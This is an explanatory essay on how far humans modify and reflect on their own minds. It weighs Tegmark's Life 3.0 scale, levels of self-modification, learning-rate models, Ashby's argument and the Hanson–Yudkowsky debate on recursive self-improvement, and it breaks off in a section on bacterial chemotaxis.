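# How far humans modify and reflect on their own minds

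## What self-modification and reflectivity mean

Self-modification is a lasting change that a system's own operation produces in how the system works. Reflectivity is a system's capacity to represent its own workings and to use that representation. Humans do some of each when they learn languages, drop habits, and think about how they think. Writers disagree about how far humans go. On a rough scale from bacteria to a superintelligent machine that redesigns itself, some writers put humans low down, arguing that the brain is a fixed learner which nobody has yet rewritten. Others put them much higher, because people already reprogram themselves through learning, reflection and culture.

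Much of the disagreement about how far humans modify their own minds is about definitions. If a woman learns Spanish at forty, both camps can agree that she has changed a great many connections in her brain, but not the cellular machinery that forms them. They differ on whether she has modified herself because one camp counts changes to the connections and the other counts only changes to the machinery. To find a disagreement that isn't just about definitions, one has to specify what is changing, what is changing it, and what the "self" includes.

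The physicist Max Tegmark gives one version of the scale in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, excerpted in Scientific American as *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?* He ranks living things by their ability to design themselves. Their hardware is the body, and their software is all the algorithms and knowledge they use to get from sensation to decision. Bacteria are Life 1.0 because evolution supplies both. Humans are Life 2.0 because they can design much of their software by learning, though evolution still supplies their hardware. Life 3.0 would design both. Tegmark allows fractions, placing mice at 1.1 and present-day humans, with their pacemakers and artificial knees, perhaps at 2.1. The scheme is easy to grasp, but it relies on a distinction between hardware and software that is hard to draw in a brain, where the knowledge is in the wiring.

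### Neurons, synapses and learning

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out a brief electrical pulse when those signals add up to enough. It passes the signal to other neurons at junctions called synapses, mostly by releasing chemicals. The strength of a synapse is how much it affects the next neuron. At this level, people learn largely because experience changes the strength of synapses, and sometimes adds or removes them. Tegmark estimates that an adult's synapses store about 100 terabytes, roughly a hundred thousand times what the DNA holds, so most of what an adult knows cannot have been there at birth.

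A learning rule is the procedure by which experience changes the connections between neurons, or the numerical values in an artificial learner. A crude example is to strengthen a synapse whenever the neurons on both sides of it fire close together in time. Synapses also differ in how readily they will change in future, and neuroscientists call a change in that readiness metaplasticity.

A brain therefore has pulses that come and go, connection strengths that last, and a procedure that changes those strengths. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) similarly divides the parts of any learning agent into transient elements that do not carry over between episodes, learned elements that change in response to feedback, and fixed elements that learning cannot change. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about which elements are fixed in humans.

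### What a change can reach

*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) classifies changes in brains and machines by the deepest level they alter. The shallowest is a change of state, which leaves every rule unchanged. When a hand jerks back from a hot stove, for example, the muscles move but the reflex stays the same. Koch points out that training can alter spinal reflexes over longer periods, so whether a reflex counts as fixed depends on how long one observes it.

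The next level is a change to a local rule, meaning a particular response or association. A deeper change alters the control rule, the procedure that selects or updates such responses. The deepest alters the evaluation criterion, the standard used to judge changes. Koch calls the four corresponding regimes fixed, local, structural and evaluative.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a standard test of mental flexibility, illustrates the differences. A participant sorts cards by colour, shape or number and is told only "right" or "worng" after each one, and the experimenter occasionally switches the correct rule without warning. Putting one card on one pile is an action. "Sort by colour" governs many such actions, and "try another rule after several wrongs in a row" governs when to give up on colour. Koch counts switching to a new sorting rule as a reconfiguration of control, which is more than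 strengthening or weakening one association. A participant who stopped caring about the experimenter's verdict and sorted the cards into pretty patterns would have changed the criterion.

Self-modification can have any number of levels. In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) distinguish systems that change their rules from systems that change the rules for changing rules. They describe a simulated world, EvoMachina, in which a "Mutator" program alters other programs and a "MutatorMutator" alters Mutators, including itself.

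Clear cases of a changed criterion are hard to find. Koch gives the example of a patient in therapy who gives up the belief "worrying protects me". This changes how the patient manages thoughts, so it is a change to a control rule. It would change the criterion only if the patient had been using the belief to decide which other changes to accept. Having a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have or to act on, does not amount to changing a criterion either. A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes is judging one of her desires, and she may go on wanting them. Koch concludes that changes of preference and cases from psychotherapy are suggestive, but that none demonstrates a person knowingly revising an ultimate criterion from within, and he treats that capacity as a hypothesis.

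Koch also notes that to choose one change over another, a system needs some standard that stays fixed while it chooses, though that standard may itself be revised later. He calls this constraint local evaluative closure. It means that neither people nor machines can revise all their standards in a single act of judgement.

### Blind and reflective change

A modification's depth doesn't determine whether the system represents what it is changing, and Koch treats this as a separate axis. In a blind modification, the system changes without representing the change, as when a person gradually and without noticing comes to dislike a food that once made her ill. In a reflective modification (Koch's word is "reflexive"), the system's representation of what is being changed helps to cause the change, as when a student sees that rereading isn't working and switches to testing herself.

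A system can also fall between the two, representing itself without being able to use the representation to change itself. If you had a complete wiring diagram of your own brain, you would know a great deal about your synapses but still couldn't alter a chosen one at will. The requirement that the representation play a causal role comes from computer science. In 1984 Brian Cantwell Smith described 3-LISP, a programming language in which a representation of the language's own interpreter could take part in running the program. In 1987 Pattie Maes made it a condition of computational reflection that a system's description of itself affect what the system does.

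Psychologists mostly study human self-modification and reflection as metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own cognition. A change can be reflective even when the monitoring behind it is poor. For example, a student who is convinced that she learns best with music on and rearranges her evenings to suit has modified her habits reflectively, even if she is wrong. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how accurate people's self-knowledge is and whether they act on it.

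### A worked example

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published an equation for Pavlovian conditioning, the kind of learning in which a tone that regularly precedes food comes to make an animal expect food:

ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

V is the strength of the association between tone and food, and ΔV is how much it changes on one trial. λ is the strongest association the food can support. α depends on the cue and β on the outcome, and their product acts as the learning rate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the animal gets and what it expected.

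If αβ is 0.3, λ is 1 and V starts at 0, the error on the first trial is 1, so V rises by 0.3. On the second trial the error is 0.7, which adds 0.21 and brings V to 0.51. On the third it is 0.49, which adds 0.147 and brings V to 0.657. Each trial closes three tenths of the remaining gap between V and λ.

Koch reads V as the local rule and the equation as the mechanism that updates it. The same example can illustrate the other depths. Suppose that after the third trial something in the animal doubles its learning rate. V does not change at that moment, so the animal responds to the tone exactly as before, and only its later learning is different. Or suppose that food stops counting as reward, so that λ drops to 0 although the food keeps coming. The same equation, with the same learning rate, then lowers V toward 0.

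| After trial 3, with V = 0.657 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Trial 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 0.760 | 0.832 | 0.882 |
| Learning rate doubles to 0.6 | 0.863 | 0.945 | 0.978 |
| Food no longer counts as reward | 0.460 | 0.322 | 0.225 |

The model also gives the bottom row for an animal whose experimenter has stopped delivering food. In that case the world changed and the animal's standard did not, but the two curves are identical, so a learning curve alone cannot show how deep a change went. Koch proposes looking at transfer, meaning improvement on tasks the learner has not practised. If the doubled rate holds for all cues, a new tone will climb to 0.6, 0.84 and 0.936 in its first three trials. Nothing in the equation can alter αβ or the worth of food, so if those changes are to count as self-modification, some further process inside the animal has to make them.

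Human learning rates vary. In *Evidence for Model-based Computations in the Human Amygdala during Pavlovian Conditioning*, people received pleasant or unpleasant liquids after various cues, and their fitted learning rates averaged 0.54 for the pleasant liquid and 0.18 for the unpleasant one. In *Scaling prediction errors to reward variability benefits error-driven learning in humans*, the rate shifted within a single task, and a constant-rate model gave the best fit for only 3 of 31 participants. A model named after John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall did better for most. *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis* explains that in Pearce–Hall learning, the learning rate has its own update formula, which raises it after recent surprise and lets it decay with time. These people can be described as changing a control rule, or equally as following a fixed Pearce–Hall formula in which the learning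 rate is one more quantity that goes up and down.

### Why it depends on the description

The same ambiguity appears clearly in computing. One two-line program starts with x = 1 and repeats. Line 1 adds 2 to x, and line 2 replaces the number in line 1 with the current value of x. After one round, x is 3 and line 1 has become "add 3"; after the next, x is 6 and line 1 is "add 6"; then x is 12. The program rewrites itself every round. A second program keeps two numbers, x = 1 and k = 2. Its first line adds k to x, and its second sets k equal to x. It also produces 3, 6, 12, but its instructions never change, because the number that the first program rewrites in its code is stored here as data.

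Real machines permit both arrangements because memory holds instructions and data in the same form. Abramsky and colleagues recall that early programmers let low-level programs overwrite their own instructions to save space, and that modern high-level languages typically keep program and data apart to prevent this. The separation is not complete, however. An interpreter is a program that takes another program as input and carries it out. The interpreter for a language such as Python can stay the same for years while the scripts it runs generate new code and run that too. The same machine can therefore have a fixed interpreter while that interpreter runs a program that rewrites itself.

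The weights of an artificial neural network correspond to the strengths of synapses. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, call them the network's program, which in traditional networks stays fixed after training. They built networks that keep rewriting their weights as they run. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, proved that a large enough network with frozen weights and a memory can match the output of any such self-rewriting network on every sequence of inputs. The frozen network stores the other network's weights in its memory as data and uses its own weights to compute how that data should change. The equivalence covers what the two kinds of network can compute, but not how easily each learns, and someone still has to find the right values for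 the frozen weights.

Sixty years earlier, the British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had taken this point to its extreme. In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) denied that any machine or organism can by itself change its own organisation, meaning the rule that determines its next state from its present one. Cosma Shalizi summarises the argument in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. If the rule depends on the state, the system is just following a different rule from the one first proposed, and that rule is also fixed. If the rule depends on an outside input, the system is not organising itself. If the source of the input is counted as part of the system, the first case applies again.

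The argument is sound, and it proves less than it seems to. Koch's own general formula has the shape Ashby would predict:

(xₜ₊₁, Oₜ₊₁) = F(xₜ, Oₜ, Wₜ)

Here x is the state, O is the system's rules, mechanisms and criteria, and W is the environment. O changes over time, but F, which governs the whole, does not. Every system has such an F, and a superintelligence would too. Schaul similarly concedes that even in agents that can rewrite any part of themselves, something always stays fixed, if only the laws of physics. So humans cannot be ranked below machines just because something in the brain stays fixed. They might be ranked lower if they have a protected level, a part of the system that makes improvements but is not itself changed by them. One of the main arguments for placing humans low is that the brain is such a level.

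Short of Ashby's limit, the term "self-modifying" is still useful when we can identify something stable enough to call a rule and distinguish changes in that rule from ordinary changes of state. This requires choosing a timescale and a level of description, and two people who choose differently can both be right.

### Where the system ends

The other choice is the system boundary, which sets what counts as part of the system. Koch's example is the training of a neural network. An outside procedure called an optimiser adjusts the weights, so the network is modified but does not modify itself. If the boundary includes both the network and the optimiser, the same event is self-modification. Koch also warns, importantly for the human case, that widening the boundary changes the object of study and does not show that the original, smaller system could modify itself.

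Ashby's homeostat is an older example. Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a reprint of the 1962 paper, describes it as a machine with a few essential variables. When conditions push these out of their safe range, an upper level switches on and randomly resets the connections of the lower level, and the machine survives if the new arrangement works. The homeostat as a whole reorganises itself, but Ashby saw no self-organisation in the lower level because the upper level makes the changes.

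For humans, the "self" in self-modification could be the brain, the whole person, the person with a notebook or a phone, or the culture. Tegmark moves between these meanings. He writes that humans design their own software, but also that family and teachers largely design a child's curriculum, so if the self is the individual child, much of the design comes from outside. He also contrasts human DNA, which has changed little in 50,000 years, with the explosion of information in brains, books and computers. That rapid change happened to humanity and its libraries, not to the brains of newborns. The broader definitions can still be legitimate, but changes in a culture don't show how far one person can change her own mind.

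### At least two measures

The top of the scale usually stands for recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. In *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) say an AI system does this when it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the changed system both for its tasks and for making further changes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes a sharper test, which is whether a change the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. A higher V would fail this test, but a better learning rate would pass. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) sets a stricter condition for the open-ended extreme, where the system revises the criteria or machinery of improvement without a fixed outside standard. Schaul observes that a process without feedback to direct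 it is only self-modification, so the result may not be an improvement.

All of these tests measure depth, and a system could pass them without any insight into its own workings. Schaul describes self-modifying agents as varying both in how much of themselves they can change and in how much access they have to their own workings. Tegmark's line combines the two measures. "Hardware" and "software" describe what changes, while "evolves" and "designs" describe whether foresight was involved. The line is doubtful even as a measure of depth. The economist Robin Hanson complained in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* that the book contains little about redesigned hardware and is at its core about AI systems that quickly redesign their own software. Taken literally, Tegmark's definitions would place such a system, if its chips stayed the same, at Life 2.0, along with a human who learns Spanish.

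Some systems have no obvious place on a single scale because they rank high on one measure and low on another. The homeostat can discard its entire lower-level organisation, but it does so at random. A man who notices that he interrupts people and trains himself to wait has changed only one habit, but he knew which habit it was and why he wanted to change it. The homeostat ranks higher on depth and the man on reflectivity, so ranking them overall would require deciding how to weigh depth against reflectivity.

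## The arguments over where humans sit on the scale

People who place humans low on the scale mostly argue that the brain is a protected level, which makes improvements but never receives them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known version of this argument in late 2008, in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast an AI could improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments. "Foom" is their word for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities.

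### The protected-level argument

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, one of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky treats a mind's power as its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Car parts put together at random will almost never make something that travels, so a process that reliably produces cars must be good at finding rare arrangements. He calls this optimisation, and counts both natural selection and human thought as examples. He also distinguishes the process that optimises from its products. Mutation, recombination and selection are far simpler than a cat, and cats do almost nothing to change how selection works.

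Applied to humans, his argument runs as follows:

1. When people solve problems, the structure of the brain does most of the optimising.
2. Humans have not rewritten that structure.
3. Inventions in the art of thinking, such as writing, science and Bayes's theorem, affect it only shallowly.
4. A machine that could redesign itself down to its machine code would have no fixed part that did any optimising.
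5. So humans differ in kind from such a machine, and human history is a poor guide to how fast it would improve.

Yudkowsky illustrates the brain's contribution by pointing out that advice to test ideas by experiment can help a person but does nothing for a chimpanzee. In "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post from December 2008, he adds that early AI researchers typed large stores of knowledge into their programs without producing real intelligence. He thinks people overlook the brain's share because they can't observe it. They know what they are seeing, for example, but not how their visual cortex works it out. These cases show that science requires a human brain, but not how to divide the credit once a human brain has science, since a person whom nobody had taught anything wouldn't get far either.

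Yudkowsky uses anatomy to argue that nobody has rewritten the brain. People today have a prefrontal cortex, a temporal cortex and a cerebellum, as the first farmers did, and when he wrote, they had not started to engineer their own genes.

Yudkowsky's example of a shallow change is Bayes's theorem, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. The inventor's own beliefs did not start shifting by that formula, because he had neither the knowledge nor the power to rewrite himself. The example is good, but it shows only that someone who learns the theorem gains a procedure she can apply on paper when she remembers to, while her brain weighs evidence in its old way the rest of the time. Yudkowsky also points out that no rationality training can turn an arbitrary person into Einstein, whereas a few genetic quirks apparently could. That compares training with one of the rarest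 brains in history, so it is weak evidence of how much training does for an ordinary person.

The remark about knowledge and power has a formal counterpart. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a finite system can make any directed change to itself without receiving its own code from outside, it must be able to produce a complete description of itself. No human can produce such a description, but the theorem is about complete self-modification, which nobody in this debate thinks humans have. It does not establish how much a system can do with a partial description.

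Yudkowsky's claim about the machine avoids Ashby's objection that every system follows some unchanging rule. He grants that machine code, and ultimately the laws of physics, would be "a protected level of a sort", but argues that they do no optimising. Physics does not make a mind good or bad at chess, whereas the brain does a great deal of optimising by itself and makes its own mistakes, whatever a school tries to teach it.

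He also admits exceptions. Sexual recombination, cells and DNA were products of evolution that changed how evolution worked afterwards, and he lists science, along with sex, as a small change of this kind. He describes the protected levels in Earth's history as "almost entirely" protected. His difference in kind therefore depends on a difference of degree, between changes that barely affect the optimiser and changes that affect all of it.

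### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky had drawn this distinction six years earlier in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), which divided a self-improving process into an improver and a pool of content that it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays roughly constant while the items in the pool make further items easier to find. His two examples were natural selection working on the genes of early humans and their ancestors, and modern human brains working on cultural knowledge. He wrote that culture took off "with essentially constant brainware". In a strongly self-improving process, improvements to the pool also make the improver more intelligent.

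In "Recursive Self-Improvement" he illustrates feedback with a bond. If you spend the interest, your returns grow in a straight line, y = mt. If you reinvest it, they follow dy/dt = my, whose solution is exponential. Strictly, though, reinvesting at a fixed rate is only the weak kind of self-improvement. Money breeds money while the interest rate stays put, much as knowledge breeds knowledge while brains stay put. To get the strong kind, the rate itself has to rise. Suppose the bond is worth $100 and pays 10 per cent a year, and in the strong case every extra $10 adds one percentage point to the rate:

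| Total, including any interest spent | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest spent | $110 | $130 | $200 |
| Interest reinvested, rate fixed | $110 | $133 | $259 |
| Interest reinvested, rate rises with wealth | $110 | $137 | $613 |

For the first few years the two reinvesting savers are hard to tell apart. Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone can forecast a self-improving AI by solving equations like these, or that the strong kind of self-improvement always achieves much. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, can be run on its own code, gain perhaps 50 per cent in speed, and never improve again. EURISKO, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, improved itself for a few rounds and then stalled. Both could modify themselves more deeply than a human can, but both were far less capable than the humans who wrote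 them.

The weak and strong kinds are also harder to separate in human history than in the table. Yudkowsky writes that science and professional specialisation "changed the exponents of our progress", which amounts to saying that they raised the interest rate, but he denies that they did so by changing the brain's algorithms. Whether human history was weakly or strongly self-improving therefore depends on whether a method of thinking belongs to the improver or to the pool, which is again the problem of the system boundary.

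### Is culture part of the machine?

Eric Baum, author of *What Is Thought?*, argued in July 2006 that culture changes thought itself, so he saw no real distinction between the weak and strong kinds. One of his examples was theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. He thought it was a complex program that people had partly built and passed on, for instance through bedtime stories and fiction. He also counted the axiomatic method as a human discovery that improves intelligence "in a core way".

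Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, answered that the instructions people give one another are like sequences of lever pulls on an enormous machine they did not build. "Try to falsify your theories" may teach a person something important, but carving it on a rock does nothing. He said that Kanzi, a bonobo, had picked up parts of what he called the human operating system but still was not going to enter college. To illustrate the limits, he invited Baum to try to make his neurons run at 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz by thinking. That is a fair example of something people cannot do, although it concerns speed, and Baum's examples concerned methods.

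Yudkowsky himself raised the objection that a child who grows up in isolation may not be much more capable than a chimpanzee, so perhaps most of the difference between the species is in what people teach each other. He replied that a child raised in darkness would end up blind, yet nobody concludes that the design of the visual cortex is stored in the light. Genes can rely on something that is always present in the environment. The analogy works for features that every human culture shares, such as language, but less well for the axiomatic method. Most people who ever lived did without it, so human genes can hardly have come to depend on it.

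He also conceded that natural selection can add only about one bit of information to the genome per generation, and that it was "certainly plausible" that much human mental software is cultural. As a rough check, he suggested that if culture supplied most of the important complexity, a sufficiently different human culture could be more alien to us than bonobos are, which he found hard to imagine.

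Baum also accepted that part of the mind is fixed but argued that this doesn't matter. The top layer of an intelligent system might have to be simple, like an auctioneer who compares bids and knows nothing about the goods, but you could make the system just as intelligent by improving only the layers underneath. Yudkowsky replied that self-improvement means an agent applying its whole intelligence to itself, wherever in the system the hard work happens. Schaul gives a more general reason to doubt Baum, which is that whatever is fixed in a learner caps how well it can eventually perform. Unless learning itself gets in the way, making a fixed part adjustable can't lower that cap and may raise it, because the learner can always restore the part's old value. So Baum is right only if the fixed layer isn't the bottleneck. An auctioneer who compares numbers correctly probably isn't a bottleneck,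 but a brain that can hold only a few things in mind at once may well be.

### What "constant brains" meant

Yudkowsky wrote in "Recursive Self-Improvement" that constant brains had produced all of human knowledge, and some commenters objected. One of them, Pearson, said that people add new cells to the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, throughout life, and that blind people who read braille devote more of the brain to their fingers. (Neuroscientists disagree about how much adult brains do either.) Yudkowsky answered that by "constant brains" he meant brains with constant adaptation algorithms, such as a procedure for rewiring through reinforcement, not brains whose network of synapses stays the same.

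After this clarification, someone who wanted to refute the claim would have to show that the learning rule had changed. A list of brain regions that people share with the first farmers is irrelevant. So is a scan that shows a cortical map shifting after practice, because the same rule could have produced the shift.

Pearson objected that nobody knew how deep adaptation in the brain goes, so it was premature to assume that a constant algorithm underlies it. He added that an optimiser does not need one, since natural selection works even though the ways organisms exchange genes and reproduce have changed.

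Yudkowsky's claim could become impossible to refute. Learning rates in the conditioning experiments shifted from trial to trial, but one can always attribute the shift to a deeper formula that stayed fixed. Yudkowsky reduces this risk by requiring a protected level to do optimising. A fixed procedure that raises the learning rate after a surprise would count because it does some optimising, while the chemistry underneath it would not. But this restriction also means that his claim depends on a particular, useful procedure staying the same, and in 2008 he offered no direct evidence that one does.

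Other commenters wanted to count more than the brain as part of the system. One argued that people immerse their brains in culture and then augment them with machinery, so anyone who looks only at neurons will miss where all the change is happening. Yudkowsky had already responded in the post to people who say that humanity is improving itself. He argued that inventing agriculture, and using the surplus to support full-time inventors, differs from rewriting your own source code, and that people should accept this distinction before they argue about whether the effects are alike. That seems right, and it fits Koch's warning about widening the system boundary.

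Tim Tyler, another commenter, argued that the loop from brains to brain design closed long ago, because intelligence has been shaping the next generation's brains through mate choice for millions of years. Yudkowsky mocked this by asking readers to imagine a cavewoman who falls for a caveman because she foresees that a slight mutation in his visual cortex will open the way to further useful mutations. Mate choice does put selection pressure on brains, but the choosers don't know which brain changes they are selecting. In this report's terms, it is blind modification of a lineage rather than a person.

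### Hanson on the choice of abstraction

In a comment under the same post, Hanson wrote that a development can look unprecedented or familiar depending on which of its features are described, so the two sides first have to settle which abstractions are most useful. He said there had been earlier cases in which one kind of growth opened up further channels for growth, and that an AI that gets smarter and so finds more ways to change its architecture might be another.

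Hanson had already given the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if improving the means of improvement were enough for runaway growth, this team should have had it. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He thought minds also improve best in small steps because, like cities, they consist of parts that depend on one another intricately.

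Yudkowsky answered that Hanson's abstraction leaves out the thing in dispute, a feedback loop into the brain's algorithms. He compared extrapolating from it to extending the law that relates a gas's temperature and compression past the point where the gas becomes a black hole. In a comment on his earlier post *Surprised by Brains*, he said he was shocked that Hanson could treat Engelbart's mouse as comparable to a bigger prefrontal cortex. It seemed entirely obvious to him that an intelligence explosion would run mainly on rewritten "brainware". The reply was that this was the key point, and that people were still waiting for him to argue for it clearly.

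Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about where humans sit on the scale. An economy can double many times without any change in how individual brains learn, so growth figures cannot show that people have modified themselves deeply. Hanson's complaint is still a good objection to the inference about AI. Even if nobody has ever changed the brain's algorithms, one would need to know how much they matter before concluding that changing them is worth more than everything people have achieved by other means.

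### Changing the training data

On the Bankless podcast, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that humans are not fully general, since they are worse at programming than at running or throwing. He imagined a more general mind that could "reprogram" itself a little when it met something unfamiliar, and become as well adapted to that as to anything else. Quintin Pope, who works on AI safety, replied in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that humans are quite good at this. When people run into something unfamiliar, they can read a book about it, talk to people who know about it, or run experiments, and he argues that these are all ways of deliberately modifying their own cognition.

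In the same passage, Pope concedes that people "might not be able to change our learning process much", but they can change their training data, the experience from which they learn. In a footnote, he gives drugs as a possible exception, since taking them may do something like changing the brain's learning rate or another hyperparameter, a setting that governs how training proceeds. He offers this as a guess and cites no evidence.

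Schaul draws a distinction that separates the two positions. Some agents act in ways that change what they will learn from later, while others act directly on their own internals, and he counts only the latter as self-modifying in the recursive sense. Picking a book is the first kind of action, because the reader chooses the input and her brain then applies whatever learning rule it has. By this report's definitions she has still modified herself, and reflectively, if she chose the book because she knew what she didn't know, but her learning rule hasn't changed. Pope and Yudkowsky therefore more or less agree on what humans can and cannot alter.

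Yudkowsky and Pope disagree about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles", a system of many specialised parts that fail without one another. On that view, the brain's design matters most, and being unable to edit it is a severe limit. Pope thinks powerful cognition comes mostly from simple learning processes applied to complex data. The transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, was designed for language, but researchers found that almost the same design could learn to recognise images, process audio and play games. Vision models and language models differ mostly in their data. Pope suspects that human brains differ from those of other primates mainly in scale. If he is right, people can get most of the control worth having over their minds by choosing the data they learn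 from.

Pope also appeals to the brain's flexibility. In sensory substitution, a person receives information from one sense through another, for instance by feeling camera images as patterns of touch on the skin. After someone loses a sense, the brain can use the regions that served it for other purposes. Pope takes both as signs that the brain's architecture does not constrain people very much. They are better evidence that one learning rule can handle many kinds of input than that anyone can change the rule, but his argument requires only the first claim.

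His other evidence comes from attempts to make machines better learners. Researchers have let neural networks edit their own weights, trained networks to act as optimisers for other networks, and had those optimisers optimise themselves. In 2023 Pope judged that most of this did not work very well compared with ordinary training on more data. Researchers have kept trying, but according to *Hyperagents* (2026), most self-improving AI systems still depend on a fixed component to make the changes.

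Data can alter how a system learns. Pope describes an experiment in which researchers took language models with different amounts of general training and taught them all from the same small set of examples. Models with little prior training relied on superficial shortcuts and memorised answers, while those with more drew broader lessons. The models with more training learned better even though the procedure for adjusting the weights was the same throughout. If schooling does something similar for people, then a person who chooses what she learns from can improve her learning without changing the brain's basic learning rule, and "shallow" in Yudkowsky's argument would be misleading.

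Yudkowsky and Pope also agree that accumulating knowledge across generations is special to humans. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky remarks that a cat learns all its life and then the information is lost. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, likewise says that in other species what each generation has learned is lost when it dies, so only genes carry information forward. They disagree about how much of the human accumulation of knowledge is due to a special brain.

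### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, puts humans higher than Pope does. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He starts from the universality of computers, meaning that even a simple one, given enough memory and time, can run any program that another can. A person with pencil and paper can also follow such a program. If another being could understand things that humans could not, Deutsch argues, its advantage would have to be speed or memory, and people can add both by using machines. He therefore denies that any mind could be qualitatively beyond ours.

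Deutsch's claim that people are universal conflicts directly with Yudkowsky's remark that humans are not fully general. It is less clear how far it conflicts with the protected-level argument, because a universal computer can run every program without altering its circuits, just as Kirsch and Schmidhuber's frozen network can reproduce the outputs of a self-rewriting one. If Deutsch is right, a fixed brain doesn't limit what people can eventually understand. Yudkowsky is concerned with how quickly and how well they come to understand it, which universality doesn't determine, since a machine can be universal whether it needs a second or a million years to reach an answer.

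Being able to compute something also doesn't guarantee being able to explain it, since someone who carries out a long program by hand may have no idea what it does. Deutsch's view requires that people can always go on to build an explanation, and the universality of computers does not by itself ensure this. His view is best read as a bet, supported by the record of science so far, that human creativity has no built-in limits on what it can explain.

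### Humans as reflective about their values

Yudkowsky's later writing about humans might look like a retreat from his 2008 position. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a web page that accompanies their book on the dangers of AI, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) state that humans are reflective and have some say in what they value. People ask themselves whether they have the right values, and sometimes try to change how they feel. Some people who did not care about slavery, because it did not affect their own group, decided within their lifetime that it mattered.

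The two claims are compatible because they concern different abilities. The 2008 argument is about whether people can redesign the machinery they think with. The 2025 page is about whether they can think about their values and change them. Someone who turns against slavery does that with the brain she already had. Yudkowsky seems to have held both views all along, rating humans high on reflectivity but low on depth. In "Hard Takeoff", posted the day after "Recursive Self-Improvement", he wondered what small set of changes could have made humans so much more capable than chimpanzees, and named reflection, "the brain modeling or controlling itself", as one obvious candidate.

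Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that this kind of reflection is limited, because people use their current preferences to decide which preferences to have next. Humans evolved to spread their genes, but people who examine their lives do not conclude that they should spend all their time at sperm and egg donor clinics. They judge by their existing preference, which is to love a few children. This resembles Koch's local evaluative closure, the requirement that some standard stay fixed while a choice is made.

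Still, the page is a little hard to reconcile with any single ranking by depth. Yudkowsky and Soares describe human values as jumbled. A person may start driving a certain route only to buy groceries and, after a hundred trips, feel sad to leave it behind because she has come to value the route for itself. If that is a change in what she ultimately values, it reaches the evaluation criterion, the deepest of Koch's levels, while her learning rule stays the same. The change would also be largely unintended, since people don't set out to become attached to a route.

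### The questions of fact

If researchers agreed on one boundary and one level of description, part of this dispute would go away. The rest depends on things they can at least try to measure.

One dispute is over whether the procedure a brain uses to learn stays constant during a person's life. Yudkowsky's argument requires it to stay nearly constant, or to vary only as some fixed and useful procedure dictates. Pearson thought nobody knew, and Pope allows for small changes, perhaps with the help of drugs. The cause of a change also matters. If learning rates drift with age, that would be evidence against constancy, but it wouldn't show that people can change their own learning rates.

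Another question is how far the benefits of a new method of thinking spread. If Baum is right that culture changes thought itself, then learning to read, or years of schooling, should improve people's performance on tasks very different from the lessons. If instruction only teaches people to use mental machinery that stays the same, most of the gains should be on tasks close to what they practised. The same evidence is relevant to Pope's position, since choosing your own training data is much more useful if some data make you a better learner.

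The sides also disagree about how much people can learn about the parts of themselves they would want to change. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper lists things that humans cannot notice or deliberately act on in themselves, including how attention is allocated, how memories form and how skills are reinforced. Several of these can be studied by experiment, so a person who cannot perceive how her memories form might still learn enough from a textbook or a brain scanner to influence the process.

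Finally, researchers still need to find out whether people ever knowingly revise the standards by which they judge everything else, or whether apparent cases are just people applying an old standard to new facts. Someone who comes to oppose slavery may have changed what she cares about, or she may have cared about suffering all along and only then learned who was suffering.

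## Self-modification in bacteria and other animals

A single bacterium can change how strongly it reacts to food, copy a piece of a virus into its own genome, and raise the rate at which its genes mutate. All three are self-modification, so even bacteria, which Max Tegmark puts at the bottom of his scale, have some capacity for it. None of these changes requires the cell to represent its own workings, but it is much harder to tell whether monkeys and chimpanzees represent theirs.

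### How a bacterium gets used to food

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a new random direction. Receptors on its surface detect food and control an enzyme called CheA. When CheA is active, it switches on a messenger protein that binds to the cell's motor and makes tumbling more likely. Food makes CheA less active, so a cell heading towards more food tumbles less and keeps going, which biologists call chemotaxis.

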